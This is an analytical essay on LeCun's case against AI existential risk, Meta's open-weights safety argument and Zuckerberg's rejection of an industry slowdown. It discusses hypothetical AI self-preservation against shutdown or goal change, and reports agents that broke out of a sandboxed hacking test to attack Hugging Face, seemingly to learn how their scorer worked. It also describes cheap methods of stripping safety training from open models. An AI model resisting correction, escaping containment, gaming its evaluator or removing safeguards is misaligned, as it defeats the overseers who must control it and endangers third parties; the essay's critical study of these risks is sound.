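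LeCun also said that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself. That is true of an errand, but not of a job that never ends, such as another participant's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. He added that even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. This is more reassuring about a single robot than about software that can run on many computers at once.

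LeCun's boldest reply was that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That may hold for chess, where both sides have to play the same game, but a rogue system could choose where and how to act. Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, thought Russell was worried that the defensive machines would carry weapons and might have flawed objectives themselves. LeCun answered that these machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

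As evidence that people correct bad objectives, LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his own point, since a platform that reached billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. LeCun called the story unremarkable, because companies notice side effects and then fix them. Both readings fit the facts, but Facebook could change the objective partly because its software did not resist, and Russell was worried about systems capable enough to resist.

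Towards the end, LeCun said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. In his view, existential threats have to be designed deliberately. By Russell's argument, the designer need not intend such a threat, because a capable machine already has a reason to stop people from changing its goal.

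*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that last step, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If this is right, a machine may have no reason to protect its goals from change. The coffee robot would still have its reason to disable the person, though, because its goal never changes.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired objectives do, again citing orangutans. That may be true of orangutans, but it is odd to expect it of the machine he wants to build, which plans by breaking a goal into subgoals. A planner that can work out that a trip to Paris requires a taxi to the airport can also work out that it must stay switched on to get there, and it will pursue that subgoal as strongly as the trip itself.

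### Guardrail objectives

LeCun's answer to Russell therefore depends on designers writing good safeguards. In his 2022 architecture, these safeguards are guardrail terms that the system adds to its task objective. Because the guardrails affect every choice, a user could give the system a new task but could not persuade it to ignore them, the way people often do with chatbots.

However, if a guardrail is only one term in a sum, the planner will violate it when the benefit to the task is large enough. If an unsafe step adds 5 to the guardrail penalty but reduces the task penalty by 6, the system will take the step. Designers could make the guardrail penalty enormous, but then it must apply only where they want it to. LeCun's paper suggests a high penalty for wielding dangerous tools, but a kitchen robot that treated this as an absolute ban could not chop an onion. The guardrail has to distinguish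 a knife over an onion from a knife near a child.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning brain-like AI, has examined this part of the design most closely. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he collects all the specifics in LeCun's paper about the module for built-in costs, which amount to a few paragraphs. LeCun lists drives that might go into the module, including hunger (in a robot, a low battery), pain, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and pleasure at other people's joy.

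Byrnes argues that some of these drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery and expects that people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious robot has a reason to escape from people who give it dull work. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but curiosity may be essential for learning. Even a useful aim, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentives.

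The kindly drives pose a different problem because nobody knows how to write them. Byrnes guesses that a developer might have people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The developer would then train a neural network to predict the scores, freeze it and put it in the module. Byrnes points out that a robot would score very well if it strapped people to beds and kept them on drips of morphine and heroin while they deliriously thanked it.

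He doesn't insist that a robot would do exactly this, but he worries that the network must score situations unlike any it was trained on, while the planner searches for whichever plan the network scores highest. Suppose the network gives a very high score to one harmful plan in every 100,000 plans. A system that picked plans at random would almost never choose one. A planner that compared a million plans would find about ten, and it would choose one if they outscored the good plans. The design has a similar weakness in its critic, a network that learns to estimate the future cost of plans the system has never tried.

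A commenter on the post objected that the module would read the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one of the problems but thought it could make labelling much harder, because people would have to label internal states they could not interpret. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people kind at least some of the time. He objects to building the capable planner first and working out its motives later.

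The 2022 design also fits badly with what LeCun told Russell in 2019, that objectives must be updatable. The paper says the built-in costs must be immutable and closed to outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Both requirements make sense, because an attacker might tamper with changeable costs and designers could not correct their mistakes in fixed ones. Perhaps LeCun means that a running system cannot alter its guardrails but its makers can correct them in the next version. They would then need to be able to switch off the old version, which Russell's robot has a reason to prevent.

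In June 2023 LeCun told The Hub that he had come to a potential solution "which we haven't built", so "we don't know if it works." Moments later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested design is a weak reason not to worry at all, though it can justify some hope.

### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun is confident about an untested design because he expects engineers to fix its faults as they develop it, as they did with the turbojet. Fortune (2023) reported his view that people are anxious because they struggle to imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe.

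LeCun told The Hub that developers would start with systems that had the right kinds of ability but were much less intelligent than people. They would run these systems in a sandbox, where they could switch them off, and gradually make them smarter. No machine would become superintelligent on the day somebody turned it on. If safe systems proved impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it."

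In the 2019 debate on instrumental convergence, LeCun acknowledged that early jetliners had lost their wings. Jet aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study the wreckage after a crash and manufacturers could change the design. This method fails if an early error cannot be undone, as would happen if an AI system escaped control and prevented people from correcting it. Bengio warned LeCun in the same debate that as tools and organisations become more powerful, mistakes become more harmful and leave less time to react. Good behaviour by a weak system is also limited evidence about a strong one, because a system that cannot disable its overseers gives no evidence of whether it would if it could.

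Bengio wondered whether LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. The number was an illustration, but small risks add up. If developers build 100 powerful systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing irrecoverably, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. LeCun uses the same formula to argue against language models. In both cases, errors matter much less if people can correct them, and LeCun's case for step-by-step engineering assumes that people will always be able to do so.

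LeCun cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, as evidence that people abandon technologies they cannot make safe. But a 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space was a major reason Orion ended. The example therefore supports government restrictions at least as well as it supports trust in engineers. LeCun opposed rules meant to stall AI development, and told his audience that month that keeping research "under lock and key" would be a mistake, according to Fortune.

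### The Munk Debate

LeCun gave The Hub interview just before he defended these views at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The debate took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

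Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. The series awards the win to the side that changes more minds, so they won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. An earlier count put the final vote at 61% to 39%. The voting system failed on the night, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and a three-point difference could easily come from who replied.

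The vote is also a poor measure of support for LeCun's argument. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too remote to worry about, whereas LeCun expected it to arrive and expected people to control it. A voter who found Mitchell convincing could have voted for their side while rejecting everything LeCun said about drives and guardrails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that it was hard enough to get the best AI system to run for an hour without crashing. OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, although their hacking test was supposed to isolate them from one another and the outside world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

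METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

That motive has nothing to do with dominance or survival, and it is quite similar to that of Russell's coffee robot. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and they got through another company's security to get information about the scorer that would help. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that AI systems could not spontaneously deviate from learned behaviour. He was describing the systems of the time, and what he said does not fit these agents. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can take harmful steps that nobody intended, even without being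 given a drive for power.

The attack is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. People had told the agents to hack, so only their choice of target and the way they worked together were surprising. The motive METR identified was also far from a wish to escape human control, and OpenAI was able to contain the agents. LeCun is partly right to reply that the agents did what people asked and that the sandboxes were leaky. But he also proposes to keep early versions of his own systems in a sandbox, and OpenAI needed about a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were behind it. Engineers had time to learn from this failure because the damage was limited. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks afterwards, much as LeCun would expect a careful developer to do.

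The agents in the break-in ran on language models, which LeCun had already called "intrinsically unsafe" in 2023, and they lacked the guardrail objectives he proposes. The break-in therefore also doesn't test the systems he wants to build, and a defender could cite it as a reason to switch to his design. But he also predicted that people would not build what they could not make safe, and that prediction covers every developer, including those who ignore his advice. He expected the industry to abandon language models, but in 2026 its leading companies were still making them more capable and giving them more to do.

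## Meta's argument that open weights make AI safer

LeCun's opposition to restricting access to AI research was also company policy at Meta. From 2023 Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while its main American rivals kept the weights of their best models private. Meta's leaders argued that publishing was safer because society copes better with a powerful technology when many people have it than when a few do. Unlike LeCun's claims about weak or docile machines, this argument could hold even if AI became very dangerous.

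### Clegg and LeCun in 2023

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, free for research and most commercial use. In *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, Confino (2023) contrasted this with OpenAI, which had once published its models but then decided that doing so was "just not wise".

Clegg defended the release on BBC radio the next day. He said the hype had "somewhat run ahead of the technology", and that many warnings of existential risk were about models that did not yet exist and that could think for themselves and reproduce. He said the models Meta was giving away fell far short of that and in many ways were "quite stupid". The computer scientist Wendy Hall had compared open-sourcing AI to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, and Clegg called the comparison hyperbole.

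Clegg was right about Llama 2, which nobody has linked to a disaster. But a model's stupidity is a reason to release that model, and doesn't help a company decide whether to release a smarter one. His defence was therefore bound to weaken as Meta's models improved.

LeCun questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open competitors. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun said that if the lobbying succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, denied the charge. In November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, LeCun again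 said that people were trying to get open models regulated out of existence, this time by using dubious studies.

His suspicion had some basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked American senators in May 2023 to consider licences for the most capable models. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported that by July 2024 some advocates of open source, including the investor and Meta board member Marc Andreessen, believed the Biden administration was preparing rules that would in effect outlaw it. But a week later the administration's own National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The EU's AI Act even favours open-source models to a point, exempting them from some of its duties unless it classes them as a systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's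 new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The charge also doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio, who had no models to sell, were worried. And a company may profit from a true warning. Meta had its own commercial reasons to want light rules for open models, but these don't make its argument false either.

### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg made the full argument on 23 July 2024 in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, which had up to 405 billion parameters and which Meta presented as the first open model to match the best closed ones. Much of the letter is about business, but the safety section divides harms into intentional and unintentional.

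Unintentional harm is harm that the people running an AI system did not intend. Zuckerberg's examples range from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers. He puts most catastrophic scenarios in this category and calls them science fiction. He thinks openness helps because outsiders can examine and improve an open system. "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote, in a passage that TIME quotes.

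Zuckerberg's answer to the risk of intentional harm depends on who is using the model. He argues that individuals and small groups gain little from today's models, which learned from material already on the internet, so the models should be compared with what an attacker could find through a search engine. He accepts that future models might let such people invent new kinds of harm. But if everyone has models of a similar generation, he says, governments and large institutions can run them on far more computing power and keep small attackers in check. He says Meta already protects its social networks this way, using its large AI systems to catch abuse by people with smaller ones.

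Mark Zuckerberg thinks secrecy would fail against a state such as China, because its spies could steal weights that "fit on a thumb drive". That description is roughly accurate, since the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. He concludes that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while universities and start-ups would go without.

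The letter therefore treats concentrated power as a danger in itself. But its answer to small attackers relies on large institutions having much more computing power than anyone else, and publishing weights does not spread computing power. The two ideas are compatible, since people can want large institutions to have more computing power than attackers without wanting one company to control AI. However, if an attacker had as much computing power as the defenders, this argument would give no reason to expect the defenders to win.

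### Scrutiny and unintended harm

Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software is only partly apt. A programmer can read Linux's source code, find a faulty line and fix it. But a model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do. Meta also kept Llama's training data private, so outsiders who found a fault could not check whether the data had caused it.

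Outsiders have still learned a great deal from open weights. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each model's refusals depended largely on a single direction in its internal activity. When they erased that direction, which they could not have done through a chat window, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. The finding helps developers understand why safeguards are brittle, but it also gives anyone who has the weights a way to remove them with little computing power.

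Finding a flaw in an open model is also less useful if the people likely to misuse the model won't install the fix. Linux users update their machines because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who wants an unsafe model has good reason to keep the old version.

Zuckerberg's argument holds for catastrophic cases only if scrutiny works before a model gets out of control, because open weights make the model harder to contain afterwards. OpenAI could move to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it was running them itself. If a stranger had been running them from downloaded weights, OpenAI could not have switched them off. Openness might still lower the overall risk of accidents if the extra research prevented enough of them, but nobody has measured whether it does.

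### Copies that nobody can recall

Meta cannot take weights back once they have spread, as it found with its first LLaMA model. In February 2023 it offered the model only to researchers it approved, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights on 4chan. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. Meta also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That was a reasonable reply about an old and fairly weak model, but it would be a poor one about a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

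A developer can publish a closed model later, but it cannot take back a model it published too early. This matters most when nobody is sure what a model can do. Users often discover new abilities months after release by connecting the model to other software or giving it more time to work.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, makes the problem worse. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used it to undo the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, with one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Training a model to refuse therefore barely slows a determined attacker, though it does protect ordinary users from bad answers.

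Closed models have a similar weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, broke its safeguards. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples or closing accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts of the hackers it reported in 2025. Their attack is evidence that closed models don't prevent serious misuse, but Anthropic noticed it because the hackers were using its servers. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring their activity.

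Developers might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering would do much less to stop an attacker who could find the right documents. The approach is more promising for biology than for hacking, where the dangerous skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

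### Attackers, defenders and time

Meta's experience with its social networks is a weak guide to catastrophic misuse. A social network can survive a filter that misses a thousand out of a million abusive posts, but a safeguard against pandemics fails if it lets even one through. Meta also owns the network it defends and can change it quickly, while hospitals, water companies and governments have to protect old systems that they cannot easily change.

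The letter says little about timing. Suppose a new model lets attackers exploit a flaw within three days, but hospitals need 60 days to install a fix. The hospitals would be exposed for 57 days, even if both sides got the model at the same time and the defenders had a thousand times the computing power. A 60-day head start for the defenders would close the gap. Delays this long have happened. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited about two months later, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England because many machines did not have the fix installed.

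Defending against biological threats is slower still. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the first Western regulator authorised a vaccine that December. More computing power might make vaccine design faster, but that took only days, and computing can do much less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this objection by August 2026, when he proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could strengthen critical systems before the models were released.

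The best recent evidence for Meta's argument is the attack on Hugging Face by agents built on closed models. According to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, Hugging Face said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This challenges the view that keeping weights secret always favours defenders.

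This does not mean that everyone should have the weights, because a closed developer could have lifted the restrictions for Hugging Face and kept them for users it did not know. But someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small organisation attacked at the weekend may not have time to apply for an exemption. Open weights avoid that delay, but they are equally useful to attackers.

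### How much a model adds

The sensible way to judge a release is by how much it adds to the abilities of people who want to do harm, which researchers call its marginal risk. Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is a version of this test. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the test more fully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. They found that most research on the dangers of open models had not measured marginal risk.

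Early studies supported Meta's argument. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In tests of Llama 3.1, Meta gave pairs of people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack and had 62 volunteers attempt hacking exercises. It reported that using the model did not significantly improve performance in either. These small studies could have missed a moderate effect, and Meta was testing its own product.

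Later results are harder to interpret. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Both models were closed, but open models have tended to catch up with closed ones, so later open releases may have similar capabilities.

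Laboratory work may be a bigger obstacle than planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The model users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. This is the best direct evidence against the claim that language models help beginners a great deal, and it supports Meta's position on the models of that time. It doesn't show what newer models could do or how much a trained biologist would gain.

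A company that assesses marginal risk one release at a time can miss how the risk accumulates, even if each assessment is accurate. If each new open model makes a certain attack 10% easier than the models already available, each release looks harmless. After ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as easy, since 1.1^10 is about 2.6, though no single company decided to allow that increase. The baseline also rises when a rival publishes a dangerous model, so a developer can use a rival's careless release to justify its own.

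But the excuse may be valid. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports Meta's comparison, in which its strongest open model scored 76.4 on a programming test and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 85. If the scores are a fair guide to hacking ability, Meta would deny attackers very little by withholding its own model. Only a restriction that also covered foreign developers would hinder attackers much, and Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models. This is the strongest form of his argument because it requires only that Meta's restraint would make no difference, not that openness is safe.

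OpenAI used a stricter version of the test when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To imitate an attacker, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They found that it still did worse than o3 and advanced open models' biological abilities only slightly. This test addresses the objection about removable safeguards much better than a test of the model as released would, but it doesn't address the slow rise in the baseline.

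### From Llama to Muse

Meta's practice became more cautious, or at least more selective, after 2024.

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at release; Meta undecided on the weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

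Zuckerberg's tone changed on 30 July 2025, when he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Zuckerberg also gave investors a commercial reason that day, saying that some models had become so large that few outsiders could use them, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

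Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. Even so, his 2025 letter is hard to reconcile with the one from 2024. If outside scrutiny makes catastrophic accidents less likely, superintelligence needs it most. Caution about publishing superintelligence makes more sense if the danger of a release grows with the model's abilities, as critics of open weights had been saying.

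Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 as the first model from Wang's new division. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the decision to keep it closed a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because Meta at first used it mainly in its own products and gave only selected partners a private preview. Two days before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta wanted to keep some parts of its new models proprietary and make sure the models added no new level of safety risk before it released open versions.

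Meta's official account gives no reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day as the model, Meta said it applied the same standards to open and closed models. It reported strong safeguards in every category it measured and said the model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. If accurate, these results make safety a less likely explanation for the closure, but they don't rule it out, since a model that is safe under Meta's monitoring can become unsafe once outsiders can retrain it. Zuckerberg also promised that day that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

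The first of these was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer with one graphics card. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and designed the model for software agents that run continuously on a user's own machine. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reported that Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2.

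In an essay he published that day, Zuckerberg argued that open releases make AI safer because wide access keeps power in balance. He also wanted American open models to overtake Chinese ones, a goal that is partly commercial and partly a matter of national policy. The only reason he suggested for Meta's pause in open releases was that its new division had needed time to get going. He wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would resume them "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". If that is the whole explanation, the closed release in April is weak evidence of how dangerous Meta thought its models were.

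According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open models through its voluntary safety tests. This spares Meta a delay, but it also removes an outside check on open releases, which, unlike other releases, cannot be reversed.

In early September, Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights, Constantin reported. On 15 October, it released an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, as it had promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the model, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted that open models can be cheaper for businesses than closed ones, though running them at scale takes considerable expertise.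 Meta's licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits some commercial uses.

Meta said it had given the open version extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. An attacker may be able to undo that training, as Lermen's team did with Llama 2. Meta's announcement also recommends software for training the model further. Meta published detailed test results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon", so outside experts could study it only after the model had spread.

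Meta has kept its most capable models, called Muse Wonder, on its own servers, according to Arab 48. The company now publishes slightly less capable models. This gives it time to watch a model in use before giving up control of it, and protects any lead Meta has over competitors. Meta has not said how much weight it gives each reason.

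## Zuckerberg's argument that markets and liability make a slowdown unnecessary

Meta decides for itself which models to publish and when, and Zuckerberg thinks every developer should set its own pace. He argued this in September 2026, days after the head of a rival company asked the whole industry to slow down. His argument holds only if companies stand to lose enough from building something dangerous that they will be careful.

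### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

The request came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing how fast models improve. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

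Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their models and training methods, roughly the access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

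Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Microsoft's Suleyman welcomed the debate. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

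Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown. He said that a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. At the same conference that day, Amodei said that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value of existing AI, so even a complete freeze would leave them plenty to do.

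### The post of 15 September

Zuckerberg replied that day in a post on X, writing that every lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace that safe training requires (Zuckerberg, 2026). He argued that part of this incentive comes from customers, who won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He expects trust and alignment to become the main differences between competing models. If so, companies competing for customers will also have to compete on alignment.

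Zuckerberg argues that the law provides the rest of the incentive, because labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm". Alexandr Wang made the same point in his own post, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*.

Zuckerberg also argued that a company can act on these incentives without waiting for its rivals. He said Meta had delayed its personal agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, which he called industry best practice. It had also committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, which he considered much safer than racing towards recursive self-improvement. He said other labs could do the same.

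Wang described a race to recursive self-improvement as "one of the riskiest pathways for potential loss of control to powerful models". Meta's leaders therefore accept that people could lose control of AI, but they disagree with Amodei about who has to prevent it. Zuckerberg told NBC News later that month, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

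### The August essay and the race he described

Zuckerberg had given his deeper reason for distrusting coordination in "The Future is for Everyone", an essay Meta published on 10 August. He thinks the greatest danger is that one company, government or AI system gains far more power than everyone else. PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay's roughly 6,500 words. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone because people's values conflict, so safety has to come from many agents that serve different people and keep one another in check.

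Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. He argues that this person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that if everybody had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are today. The example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Meta plans to offer a free version of its agents and to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer. Wide access would prevent a monopoly, Zuckerberg's main concern, but it would not make people equally powerful.

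The essay also makes an argument that fits badly with his September post. Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not give them substantial computing power to do so "will inherently fall behind". A reporter for the newsletter Sources, who had interviewed him, found this the most novel part of the essay. The argument describes a race in which each lab has to do something risky because the others might. Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive on self-improvement while still using most of it for people.

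His own figures make that pledge look weak. He says a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. If Meta gave 80% of its computing power to users and 20% to such a system, and the system made its own share 100 times as efficient, the 20% would produce 25 times as much intelligence as the 80%. Meta could prevent this by applying the same improvements to the computers that serve users. In August, Zuckerberg said that people must direct most of the intelligence, but the September pledge covers only computing power and gives no percentage.

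He also wrote in August that if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour, labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". A month later he told NBC that coordination was unnecessary. The two statements are compatible if he thinks no such sign has appeared yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not improving themselves, so he could say they did not meet his condition. But waiting for a sign is risky if the system improves quickly, because the labs would have to negotiate an agreement after the harmful behaviour had started.

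### Faults that customers cannot see

Customers are good at punishing faults they notice. If Muse books the wrong flight, its user will complain or switch to another agent. Rare faults are much harder to notice. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in ten million tasks. A person who gives it ten tasks a day would see this about once every 2,700 years. Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026) put Muse's daily users at 1.8 million in October, and if each gave it ten tasks a day, the fault would occur almost twice a day across all users. Meta could find it in its records, and journalists might hear of it, but no customer could have compared two agents and chosen the one without the fault.

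Customers also have little information about a model's safety before they buy. Meta released Muse Wonder in October before publishing the full safety report, according to *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau*, an article on the French site Developpez.

Popularity is poor evidence of safety. Zuckerberg argues in his essay that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Yet billions of people used Facebook and Instagram while, according to dozens of US state attorneys general, Meta was misleading the public about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers.

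The market also rewards models for obeying the user, even when that harms other people. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve their goals, within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. Customers will certainly avoid a model like that, but someone who wants to break into a hospital's network will also prefer a model that does what it is told, and the hospital's patients have no say in that choice. Any protection for people other than the user has to come from the legal and safety limits, which Zuckerberg mentions only briefly.

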